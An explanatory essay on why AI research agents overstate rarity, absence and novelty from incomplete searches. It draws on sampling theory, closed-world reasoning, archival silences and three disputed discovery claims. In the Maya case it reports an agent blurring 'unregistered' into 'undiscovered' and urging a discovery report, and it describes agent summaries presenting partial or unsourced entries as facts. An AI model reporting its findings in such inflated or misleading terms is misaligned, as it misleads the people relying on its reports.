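# Teaching AI research agents not to infer frequency or absence from convenience samples

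## How a handful of documents becomes a claim about the world

A research agent is a language model that searches, reads and writes a report over many steps, with tools such as a search engine and a web browser. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one, and *Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, says they are meant for open-ended research tasks that end in a comprehensive output. The reports often go beyond what any single document contains. An agent will write that a practice is rare, or that nobody has ever tried it, based on the documents its searches happened to return. Often nothing shows that those documents cover the matter.

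Suppose a user asks an agent how hospitals keep people from interrupting nurses who are preparing medicines. The agent reads 40 documents. One describes a hospital whose nurses wear a "do not disturb" vest on the medicine round. None mentions a hospital that diverts the ward's phone calls during the round. The agent reports that vests are "rare" and that no hospital diverts its calls. Either statement could be true, but the agent counted documents and then wrote about hospitals. Forty is a realistic number of documents. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search tools, found that six deep research agents averaged between 3.6 and 57.2 sources per answer.

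The population is the full set of things a claim is about, seen or unseen, which here means every hospital. Coverage is how much of the population a source or search includes. The agent has no direct access to either, because a model writes only from what it learned in training and from its context. The context is the text available to it at that moment, including the question, the search results, the pages it opened and its own notes.

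### From the question to the sentence

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides an agent's work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Documents drop out throughout this process, and the later stages keep little record of which ones.

An agent can start losing relevant documents as soon as it writes a query. A search for "do not disturb vest" may miss British pages that call the same garment a tabard. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an account of the AI company's own research agent, agents often default to long, specific queries that return few results. The search tool then ranks what it finds. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), a method for training research agents to plan, each search returns only ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. The agent doesn't see anything ranked lower, and it doesn't open all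 ten. Testers at Anthropic noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that exist to rank well in search, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs.

An agent can also open a page without reading all of it. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* returns only a summary of whatever bears on the query. If the agent asked about vests, the summary may well omit a line about phone calls. The claim "None of the 40 documents mentions diverted calls" can therefore be false even of those 40 documents, before anyone generalises from them.

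Then come the notes. Anthropic's system splits a question among subagents, which search in parallel and report to a lead agent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives the proportions: a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) and hand back a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. A summary that short has room for findings. Failed queries and pages that would not load are the obvious things to cut. In the hospital example, the vest might travel like this:

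- The subagent's working notes: "One hospital uses vests. Found in 1 of the 40 documents I read, most of them from two queries."
- Its summary for the lead agent: "Vests: one example found."
- The report: "Vests are rare."

The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the 40, the two queries and the qualifier "in what I read", so "one example found" now reads as if someone had surveyed the world's hospitals. The error appears a step later, when the lead agent has to write about vests and has only the word "one" to work from.

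Long runs can also lose information. When an agent's history grows too long for the model to take in, many systems have a model summarise it and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that prose summaries erase provenance, the record of where each statement came from. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries that a widely used compressor wrote while an agent carried out tasks in simulated apps. Among entries that recorded exact identifiers, at most 3.4% had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. The figure was 21% for entries under "Decisions" and 67.7% for those under "Open TODOs". The agent then treated all of them as facts. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. One of the patterns they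 list is a partial result that the summary presents as complete. The tasks were errands rather than research, so the percentages may not carry over, but a research agent's summary could easily turn "none so far" into "none" in the same way.

Evidence can also disappear entirely. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) identifies two points where this happens. The software around the model may cut a tool's result to fit a size limit, or a subtask may produce a finding and fail to pass it on. In either case, the model that writes the verdict sees no gap, because an empty result looks the same whether there was nothing to find or the finding was lost.

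Finally, the model may widen the claim as it writes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them. Models often left out details that limited a study's scope, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in their summaries as in human ones. The models tested, such as ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date, but more recent work lists the same error. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) sorted real failures in deep research reports by stage, and under generalisation it listed over-generalising and neglecting qualifiers, which would include dropping a phrase like "in what I read".

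### Convenience samples and random samples

The 40 documents are a convenience sample, meaning cases that the agent examined because they were easy to get, with unknown and unequal chances of being included. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) defines a random sample, also called a probability sample, as one in which every unit of the population has a known, positive chance of selection. In other samples, those chances are unknown and may be zero, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023).

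To sample hospitals at random, someone would draw 40 by lottery from a register of all hospitals and phone each one. If one of the 40 used vests, 2.5% would be a fair estimate of the share of hospitals that do, with a calculable margin of error. The agent's "one in 40" doesn't support that estimate because it counts documents the agent found. A hospital that publishes nothing had no chance of being included, and the 39 documents that don't mention vests don't show that 39 hospitals lack them, since most may simply be about something else.

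Even if each document covered one hospital and made clear whether its nurses wore vests, the count would settle very little. Let *f* be the true share of hospitals that use vests. Let *r* be how many times as likely a vest-using hospital's document is to reach the agent as another hospital's. The share of vest-using hospitals to expect among the documents read is then

*s* = *rf* / (*rf* + 1 − *f*).

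Suppose vests are so routine that hospitals seldom write about them, and *r* is one tenth. If one hospital in five uses them, *s* is 2.4%, or about one document in 40. Now suppose vests are so new that every hospital that adopts them writes about it, and *r* is ten. If one hospital in 400 uses them, *s* is again 2.4%. The same 40 documents are consistent with both cases, and we can't determine *r* from them.

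Reading more documents does not help if *r* stays the same. The standard example is the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots before the 1936 presidential election, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* that the magazine's polls had correctly predicted the winner of every previous presidential election since 1920, but that record had not shown that the method was sound. An agent that reads 400 documents instead of 40 from the same queries is in much the same position.

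Baker and colleagues accept that inferences from a convenience sample can be valid when they rest on an explicit model whose assumptions hold. Lohr (2022), in *Comments by Sharon L. Lohr on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, asks for the statistics to come with evidence that the assumptions hold. Random samples also fall short of the textbook version, as Bailey and Brick note that prominent political polls often have response rates of 1% or 2%. They add that a convenience sample may do when the researcher knows that the population is very uniform. If one law required all hospitals to store morphine in the same way, a few documents could support a claim about most of them, but the agent would need to know about the law and mention it.

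### Four kinds of claim

How much the agent needs to know about its sample depends on what it wants to claim.

| Claim | In the example | What would establish it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | "Some hospitals use vests" | A reliable document for each case | Proof that the documents are wrong |
| It is this common | "Vests are rare" | Counts of cases and of hospitals, plus a grasp of how both got into the sample | A better sample with a different rate |
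| It is the only or first one | "This hospital was the first to use vests" | The case itself, plus coverage of the places where an earlier one could be | One earlier case |
| There is none | "No hospital diverts its calls" | Coverage of all hospitals, or a search that would very probably have found a case | One case |

A research agent is best placed to make claims of existence. One good document proves that a hospital somewhere uses vests, no matter how the agent found it or what else the agent failed to read. Every other claim in the table is partly about the unread documents.

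"Rare" is a frequency claim and needs the same support as "2.5%", even though it sounds more modest. "First" and "only" make absence claims, which are claims that something does not exist or never happened. For example, "the first hospital to use vests" means that no hospital used them before. Absence claims like these are easy to accept without checking because they are attached to a real case with a source, but the source usually supports only the case.

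Small gaps in the evidence also threaten absence claims more than frequency claims. Suppose a register covers 95% of hospitals and records whether nurses at each one wear vests. If it shows no vests, at most 5% of hospitals use them, so "rare" is a reasonable word. "None" is still unproven, because a single hospital in the missing 5% could refute it. A larger gap can badly distort a frequency claim if the missing cases differ systematically from the recorded ones. An absence claim can fail because of a gap of any size, unless the agent has some reason to think the gap contains no counterexamples.

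### Closed worlds and open worlds

Computer scientists have had names for this problem since the 1970s. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) uses an airline database as its example. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities. The reader is making the closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the list is false, rather than the open-world assumption, under which it is unknown.

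The closed-world assumption saves a great deal of writing because a database doesn't have to record negative facts. Reiter gives a small table of four teachers and three students, with four true pairings of teacher and student. Recording the negatives too would take eight more entries. With neither those entries nor the assumption, the question "who does not teach student B?" gets no answer, although any person reading the table would name two teachers. An airline would have to record vastly more negatives than flights. But the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain". An airline has that knowledge of its own flights, and its timetable exists to list them.

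A web search does not draw on a complete list of hospital practices. When it returns nothing on diverted calls, an agent should make the open-world assumption that the practice may still exist. Even a very large collection of text is incomplete. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to concepts that do not exist, counted a concept as nonexistent if it did not appear in a large web corpus. A later web search flagged 4.6% of the concepts as existing, so these had been wrongly counted as nonexistent. Removing them did not change the findings.

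*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) describes a record that shows a piece of software passed its tests but contains nothing about approval for release. If the record of approvals is complete, the software has no approval, but if the record is incomplete, the same facts leave its status unknown. Most real research mixes these two assumptions. An agent that consults both an official register and a news search is working in a locally closed world, where some kinds of fact have a complete record and others do not.

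Completeness also depends on the question. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) ask whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title. They show the same list of titles under different descriptions, and none of the titles contains the phrase. If the list is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown". If it is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is the complete official index of the main track alone, the answer is "unknown" again, because the question also covers the other tracks. Their rule is that "no" requires a source that is complete for its own scope, and that this scope must include everything the question covers. By the same rule, Air Canada's timetable cannot settle whether another airline flies from Vancouver to Toulouse.

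### What each error costs

Min and colleagues use the term over-closure for a model answering "no" when the evidence does not cover the question. In the hospital example, the user might drop the idea of diverting calls because nobody seems to do it, or spend months designing a scheme that a hospital two towns away already runs. False claims of absence are hard to catch because, unlike most false claims that something exists, they come with no document the reader can open and check. Checking a report's citations does not solve this because, as Huang and colleagues point out, it skips claims without citations. Absence claims have damaged the credibility of announced discoveries.

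Under-closure is the opposite error, in which the model answers "unknown" although complete evidence justifies "no". A pharmacist who asks whether a condition appears on a drug's complete list of contraindications can get a definite answer from the list. Belardinelli and colleagues found that several models asked for more information in such cases, when the record they had been given already justified "no". An agent that cannot conclude "no" also has trouble ending a search. Anthropic reports that its early agents searched the web endlessly for nonexistent sources.

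Some researchers therefore want agents to be bolder. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) treats the ability to "confidently prove non-existence" as the hallmark of an autonomous research agent. One of its tests asks for the core arguments of an invented Goldman Sachs report on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation. The agent passes if it finds no trace of the report and concludes that there is none. The agent is clearly right not to make up the arguments, but its conclusion that the report does not exist is less well supported. The testers know this conclusion is correct because they invented the report, but a real report sent only to clients might leave no trace either. From the search alone, the agent could conclude that the report probably does not exist, if such reports normally leave traces.

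When an agent says that something is "probably" absent, its confidence should be calibrated. This means that about 80% of the absence claims it makes with 80% confidence should turn out to be true. Calibration alone isn't enough, though. If half of all absence claims are true, an agent that gives each one 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but unhelpful, because it doesn't show which claims are more likely to be true. To do that, it needs to know something about its coverage.

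When the evidence doesn't settle a question, the agent should abstain from giving a definite answer, but it can still give the user useful information. The hospital agent could have written that one of its 40 documents describes vests, that it saw no mention of diverted calls in the extracts it read, and that its search could not reach hospitals that publish nothing about their medicine rounds.

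## Three claims of discovery that rested on incomplete searches

Calling something a discovery is a claim of absence, because it implies that nobody had found it before. Between October 2025 and November 2026, people who knew of earlier work objected to claims of novelty about a Maya site, a list of mathematical problems and an enzyme. The three cases became known because of these objections, so they can't show how often agents get novelty wrong. But the cases left a public record, which makes it possible to separate what the agents found from what people then announced.

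### A Maya site missing from the register

In October 2026 Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google who is not an archaeologist, asked his agents to look for Maya ruins in NASA's public lidar data. Lidar maps the ground under a forest by firing laser pulses through gaps in the canopy. As Miotti recounts in *My AI Agents (Re)discovered a Maya Site in 72 Hours*, the agents turned about 1,200 square kilometres of jungle into images. Then 48 of them searched the images one by one for pyramids, platforms and plazas, discarding natural hills, sinkholes and roads.

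By morning they had flagged many possible settlements. Miotti asked them to check which of these "haven't been discovered yet" and to search the literature and the archives. A few hours later an agent replied that one major village "doesn't seem to have been registered". It suggested that he write to Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History (INAH) to ask whether the site was in its register. INAH answered on 21 October that it had no registered archaeological site at that location.

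Miotti took this to mean that nobody had mapped the site. The first version of his post, which Tangermann (2026) quotes in *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site*, announced a site that "as far as anyone can tell, no one had reported before". The Verge and TechRadar covered the story. But a team led by the archaeologist Francisco Estrada-Belli had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper, using NASA lidar that covered 95,000 square kilometres. In a correction added on 11 November, Miotti wrote that the agents had missed the paper in their literature search.

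The agents searched the ground thoroughly, image by image, but they searched the literature much less well, and the claim of novelty depended entirely on the literature. The numbers that made the story impressive, 48 agents and 1,200 square kilometres, are evidence that there is a site on the hilltop, but not that archaeologists had overlooked it.

It is less clear how the agents missed the paper. Their queries may not have returned it, it may have ranked too low for them to open, or they may have opened it and found nothing that matched. A study of 95,000 square kilometres is unlikely to describe every site in its text, and a small centre might appear only as a dot on a map or a line in a data file. An agent that read a summary of the text would then be unable to tell that the study included the site.

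INAH's answer did not fill this gap, because Miotti wanted to know whether anyone had found the site, and people can find a site without registering it. The archaeologist Sarah Parcak made the same objection, that absence from the Mexican government's database "doesn't mean it is unknown/unmapped". The reply also added little to the agent's own report, which had already suggested that the site was unregistered. Nobody had asked INAH to search the research literature, though its reply looked like independent confirmation because it came from a government. If most known sites get registered, a missing entry is some evidence that a site is unknown, and the larger the share registered, the stronger that evidence is.

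The lidar dated from 2013 and was public, so archaeologists using the same data were the people most likely to have found the site already. For a better check, the agents could have looked for every paper that used NASA's lidar of the region and compared the site locations in those papers with the hilltop's. Miotti could also have asked a specialist. Estrada-Belli had images of the site, which he shared with Parcak after the story spread, and emailing him would have taken no more effort than the letter to INAH.

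The agent's statement was hedged and true, since the site was not in the register. Miotti changed "registered" to "reported", but the agent made that step easy. He had asked which sites nobody had discovered, and it answered using "registered" without pointing out the difference. Then, in Miotti's telling, it advised him to "write a report on your discovery". It could have told him that it had found no mention of the site in the papers it read, and that it had not checked the studies based on the same lidar. That would still have justified a letter to INAH, because the site was new to the register.

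### Solved problems on a list of open ones

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, launched ErdosProblems.com to catalogue them and track progress. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) explains that the site's "open" label roughly indicated that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In effect, the label meant that the site's maintainer knew of no solution, but a reader would naturally assume that nobody had solved the problem.

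The difference between existence claims and absence claims became obvious in October 2025, when OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that a website listed as "open". Anyone could check the model's existence claims by opening the papers. The website's labels, which implied that no solution had been published, were wrong. Anyone who had relied on them to decide what was new would have mistaken ten old results for discoveries.

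Feng and colleagues, most of whose engineers work at Google DeepMind, knew about this problem when they ran their own study two months later. They gave all 700 problems then marked "open" to Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. The agent's own verifier narrowed its responses to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these, and judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of the 63, 50 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, which left 13 meaningful answers.

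Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found the published solutions to five of them. For the other four, it worked out a correct solution, and people later found an earlier one. The answers to the remaining four problems seem to be new, although two settle only part of a multi-part problem.

At one stage the team had counted nine new solutions rather than four. The count fell as they searched the literature, consulted outside experts and published their results. None of the reductions came from errors in the mathematics. Feng and colleagues describe even their final classification as an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people had discovered the remaining solutions years ago but never published them because the results did not seem important enough.

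Searching for the problem would often have missed the earlier solution. One solution was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently made without knowing that it answered a question of Erdős's. Another problem was a variant of one set in 2012 to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search for Erdős's name or the problem's number on Bloom's website would probably find neither. An agent would have to restate the result in several ways and search for each version, including more general theorems that contain it as a special case. It might still need help from a specialist who remembered the remark.

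Checking novelty took longer than anything else in the study because it meant searching a literature no one has read in full for a document that might not exist. Checking a proof is a bounded task, since everything that matters is on the page. Computer verification of proofs does not help establish novelty, because an old result passes as easily as a new one.

Others were quicker to announce results. Social media users credited another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, with solving problem 333 on the list. Feng and colleagues could correct them quickly because Aletheia had already found the solution in the literature. In all, Feng and colleagues name four problems for which people announced new AI-assisted solutions before anyone noticed that the literature already contained one.

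In these cases the agents' main contribution was a proof. People claimed the proof was new largely because they trusted the "open" label. An agent's working notes cannot establish that a proof is original either. The team read Aletheia's reasoning for the four rediscoveries and confirmed that Aletheia had not copied the published solutions directly, but it might have absorbed them in training, a danger the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

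### What nine in 13 can tell us

The 13 problems are a selected sample, so we can't conclude from the nine that already had solutions that about 69% of the "open" problems on the list did too. A problem got into the sample only if Aletheia produced an answer and mathematicians accepted that answer as meaningful. Both were more likely if someone had already solved the problem, because the agent might find the solution and because a problem that people have solved in passing is probably easy.

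The formula from the hospital example shows how much this matters. Let *f* now be the share of the 700 problems with a solution in the literature, and let *r* be how many times as likely those problems were to end up among the 13 as the rest. Nine in 13 would suggest that *f* is 69% if *r* were 1, but about 10% if *r* were 20. The study gives no value for *r*, but it does establish that at least nine of the 700 problems, or 1.3%, had solutions that the website did not record.

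Feng and colleagues attribute the "open" status of the problems their agent resolved to obscurity rather than difficulty, but do not extend this conclusion to the rest of the list. The same selection affects any tally of AI successes in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because people rarely disclose AI's failures.

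Their remedy is a benchmark of 68 fixed problems that were open as of August 2026, which Bloom chose from 652 open problems on his website. The benchmark depends on the "open" label being right, because open problems are used so that a model has no complete solution to reproduce from the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom write as if the label guaranteed this, but in October 2025 ten problems labelled open already had published solutions.

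They have a better argument, based on how Bloom selected the problems. He picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and mathematicians have given most of them a great deal of attention in recent decades. If someone had published a solution to one of these, specialists would very probably know. This argument does not cover the other 584 problems, some of which may be as obscure as the ones Aletheia answered, and it is weaker for any of the 68 that attracted little attention. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five models tested, resolved 3% of the 68, or about two problems, so one wrong label could change a score substantially.

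AI has since solved famous open problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, number 90 on Bloom's list, and in July a mathematician presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 had found. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his list to measure AI progress, calls the solutions to number 90 and two other well-known problems a "watershed moment". The novelty of these solutions was easy to establish because mathematicians had written numerous papers on the three problems and published partial results, and they would almost certainly have heard of a complete solution. For an obscure problem, there may be nobody who would know of an earlier solution.

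### An enzyme system that another laboratory knew

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) says that the company's model Claude "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours looking for new and interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

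The agents had 1.9 billion clusters of proteins to search, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the accompanying technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them down to 20 for further study. One of the top candidates came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme sat next to a partner gene and a series of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

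Anthropic claimed a narrower discovery than the headline suggests. James O'Donnell explains in MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* that the agents had found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme, not a new DNA sequence. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before. Its announcement acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, as the AI news blog Bot Mutiny points out in *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

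Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. The New York Times reported his objection in an article that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had nicknamed them "jumbotrons". More importantly, he said that they had known for more than a year about the repeats, which were what Anthropic presented as new. In a later interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu, published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that the overlap went beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses.

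His team had not published any of this by the time of that interview on 16 October. Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Mestre's account does not contradict that statement, since his team could have found the repeats first and Anthropic could have been the first to describe them publicly. The public evidence that his team was first is mostly his own word, although Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

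Mestre also questions whether the agents found the system independently. His team had used Claude heavily and shared unpublished material with it, and he worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' transcripts and says that its molecular biologists have no access to them. Mestre told Anadolu that he could not say for certain whether his data had played a part, and nobody has published evidence that settles the question. This is separate from the question of who was first, because the agents could have found the repeats on their own and still have come second.

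A longer search would not have uncovered the Copenhagen work, because it was unpublished. Asking several laboratories that study reverse transcriptases in phages whether they recognised the pattern might have revealed it. Anthropic did consult one prominent outsider, Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, who reviewed the report before publication. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the finding was "genuinely intriguing" and "merits further investigation", but neither comment addresses whether someone else already had it. Asking more widely can be difficult, because a company may not want to show its results to competitors, and a laboratory with unpublished findings may not want to reveal them by answering.

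As in the Maya case, the search covered the objects far better than it covered what people knew about them. Genetic databases can show that a pattern exists and looks unusual next to other sequences, but they do not record which biologists have noticed it. Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts of the agents' sessions as evidence that Claude spotted the enzymes by reading their DNA and recognising the repeats as atypical. The transcripts are good evidence of how the agents found the pattern, but they do not show whether anyone had found it before.

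People were responsible for the public claim of novelty, whatever the agents' reports concluded. Six people wrote the technical report, which called ART a "novel family" in its abstract, and Anthropic put "novel" in its headline. Scientists often give credit to whoever publishes first, and by that standard the word may be defensible. But many readers would take "discovered" to mean that nobody had known about the system, which Anthropic had no basis for claiming. Its reply to Mestre was more careful because it covered only published work and what the company was aware of. Had the announcement used the same wording, his four years of unpublished research would not have contradicted it.

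## Tracing how documents reached the agent and which ones could not

All three searches missed something that existed, but for different reasons. The Maya site was in a published paper, the answer to one of Erdős's questions was in print but worded unexpectedly, and the Copenhagen team's work on the enzyme was unpublished. An agent with only an empty search result cannot tell which of these happened, though each calls for a different next step: checking the paper's data files, rewording the query, or writing to a laboratory.

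The agent has to reconstruct the selection process, meaning the steps that determine which cases reach its context. One way is to imagine a case that would prove the claim wrong and trace how it would get there. If the claim is that no hospital diverts its calls during the medicine round, the agent supposes that one does and asks how a sentence about it could reach the context. Someone would have to write the practice down, and someone would have to keep the document. It would then have to be catalogued, scanned and indexed for search, and the agent would have to find it with its query and include the practice in its notes.

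At each stage, the agent should ask who or what selects the documents, what trace a lost document would leave, and whether the selection depends on the thing it wants to count. The last question matters most for frequency claims. If a stage discards half of all documents at random, the sample shrinks but the shares stay about the same. If it instead discards half of the documents about vests and keeps all the others, the share about vests falls. Even random loss can undermine an absence claim, because it can remove the only counterexample.

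| Stage | What tends to drop out | Trace of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone records the event | Routine practice, failures, people with no say in the record | Usually none, sometimes a mention in another party's records |
| Someone keeps the record | Papers of defunct organisations, drafts, unwelcome results | Retention rules, gaps in numbering, a register of what once existed |
| Someone catalogues it | Single items in a box that has one description for everything | A catalogue entry much vaguer than the material |
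| Someone digitises it | Older, local and rarely requested material | A catalogue entry with no online copy |
| A search engine indexes it | Text in scanned images, behind paywalls or on sites that block software | A title without searchable text, or very different counts from two indexes |
| A query matches it | Documents that use another word or language | New results when the agent rewords the query |
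| It ranks high enough | Everything below the cut-off | A total larger than the number of results shown |
| The agent opens it | Dull titles, pages that fail to load | Results in the log that the agent never fetched, error messages |
| It is still in the context | Side remarks, failed queries, qualifiers | Differences between the log and the final notes |

Stages lower in the table leave better traces. Everything from the query onwards happens during the agent's own run, so a complete log would include it. Other people hold the evidence about cataloguing, digitisation and indexing, often on a database's help page. A practice that nobody recorded may leave no trace, and then the agent can learn of the loss only from knowing how people in that field behave. For example, a nurse could tell it whether wards usually write about vests.

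### What people did not record or keep

Archivists call such gaps archival silences. In *Silencing the Past*, Trouillot (1995) says they arise at four moments: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives from what the archives hold, and the later judgement of significance. The first two correspond to the top of the table, and an agent's search and report belong to the third. The fourth probably affects the agent too, since people cite and link to what they already consider important, and search engines rank those documents higher. Trouillot cautions that the moments are conceptual tools and that they overlap. The same is true of the nine stages, and a document can skip some of them, as a web page skips scanning.

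One of Trouillot's cases is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution. In 1802 he fought a guerrilla war in the northern mountains that neither the French nor their local allies could suppress. The French commander, Leclerc, told Napoleon that a single day of one offensive had cost him 400 men. Soldiers under Henry Christophe, a rival general who later became king, killed Sans Souci. In the papers of General Rochambeau, Leclerc's successor, Trouillot found more than 50 entries on Fressinet, a fairly minor French general, 11 on Christophe and one on Sans Souci. A French general's papers are mostly about the French, so an agent that measured importance by the number of entries would wrongly rank Fressinet first and Sans Souci last.

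The colonel disappeared from view again at the retrieval stage. Christophe built a palace called Sans Souci about ten years after the killing, and Frederick the Great already had one at Potsdam, so a search for the colonel's name is likely to return palaces. The main facts of the colonel's career had been in published works since the late eighteenth century, but historians seldom used them and often left out even his rank and first name.

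Plantation registers show how an ordinary bookkeeping habit can distort a count. According to Trouillot, planters in the Caribbean often did not register a newborn slave who was likely to die, and added the child later if it survived. They did this to save work, not to hide births, which affected their supply of labour. An estimate of infant mortality from these registers would be too low, because most of the missing babies died.

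Trouillot concludes that adding neglected sources is useful but does not by itself remove the silences. His cases are histories, not measurements, so they show the direction in which losses bias the record but not how much is lost. Losses can be enormous even when nobody intends to suppress anything. The US National Archives, for example, preserves less than 5% of the records the government generates in a year.

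Archivists have taken up Trouillot's argument and qualified it. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *archival silence* quotes Thomas (2017), who reasons that if Trouillot is right there will always be silences, so the task is to manage them properly and recognise them for what they are. Carter, in *Of Things Said and Unsaid*, points out that marginal groups sometimes withhold their records from archives to exercise power. An agent can't fill that gap by searching harder, and it would be wrong to conclude that such a group had nothing to record. Cook (2009) complains that outside theorists write about "the Archive" as if nothing happened in real archives. This is only partly fair to Trouillot, who describes archiving as the active selection of producers, evidence and themes. But Cook's point is useful to an agent, because archivists' work leaves paperwork. For example, a retention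 schedule can show that an office destroys its complaint files after six years, in which case a lack of older complaints means very little.

### What did not come back

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that passed a filter as if they were all the cases. Its best-known illustration is a story from the Second World War, in which American officers wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to put it around the engines, where there were few holes, because planes hit there had not returned.

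Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, reprints eight wartime memoranda that are almost entirely mathematics and do not contain this scene. The relevant argument is more useful to an agent than the story. Suppose a plane has two areas, and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may bring the plane down. Wald shows that nobody can tell which is true from the returning planes alone. The analyst also needs to know where hits fall on all planes, and Wald suggests getting this from the spread of the guns or by test-firing dummy bullets.

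Once that is known, the calculation is short. Let *γ* be the share of all hits that fall on some part of the plane, *δ* that part's share of the hits on returning planes, and *q* the chance of surviving a hit anywhere. The chance of surviving a hit on that part is then

*q*(part) = (*δ*/*γ*) × *q*.

Wald's worked example uses invented data, in which 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's area but have only 39 of the hits, or 19.3%. With *q* at 0.85, 39% of hits on an engine are fatal, compared with 5% of hits on the fuselage. This calculation assumes that earlier hits do not weaken the plane. In the last memorandum, Wald remarks that figures like these can guide where to put armour, which is as close as he comes to the advice in the story.

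Wald knew how many planes had taken off, and he could find out where hits fell before any planes were lost. From this he could work out the chances of survival. A research agent usually lacks both kinds of information, and its problem is the reverse of Wald's. It wants to know how common vests are in all hospitals, so it would need to know how likely documents about them are to reach it. Without either figure, it faces the same problem as in the example of the two-area plane.

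*The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman's attempt to separate the record from the legend, contains a good example of an absence claim. Casselman had the memoranda and two vague mentions in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, a member of the same wartime research group, and he wrote that everything beyond these must count as fiction or, at best, plausible reconstruction. The statistician Stephen Stigler then pointed him to another note, in which Wallis recalls that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald saw why this was a mistake. The note was a reply to comments on the memoir and was printed after it in the same journal, but Casselman had read only the memoir. Wallis was writing nearly 40 years after the events, so the note is not strong evidence for every detail, but it does support the core of the story.

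Wald's memoranda only just survived. Wallis had collected loose papers when the group's office closed in 1946, and he found them in a large box when he moved house around 1980. He gave the box to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who read everything, decided that most of it was not worth preserving and kept only Wald's papers. If someone else's note in the box described a meeting about armour, DePoy did not keep it.

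### What nobody published

Positive results are more likely to be published, a tendency called publication bias. It is normally hard to measure because nobody lists the unpublished studies. Drug trials are an exception, since companies that want a drug approved in the United States have to register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals.

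The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that in Turner and colleagues' opinion conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative. Someone who read only the journals would conclude that 94% of the trials had positive results, while the FDA considered 51% positive.

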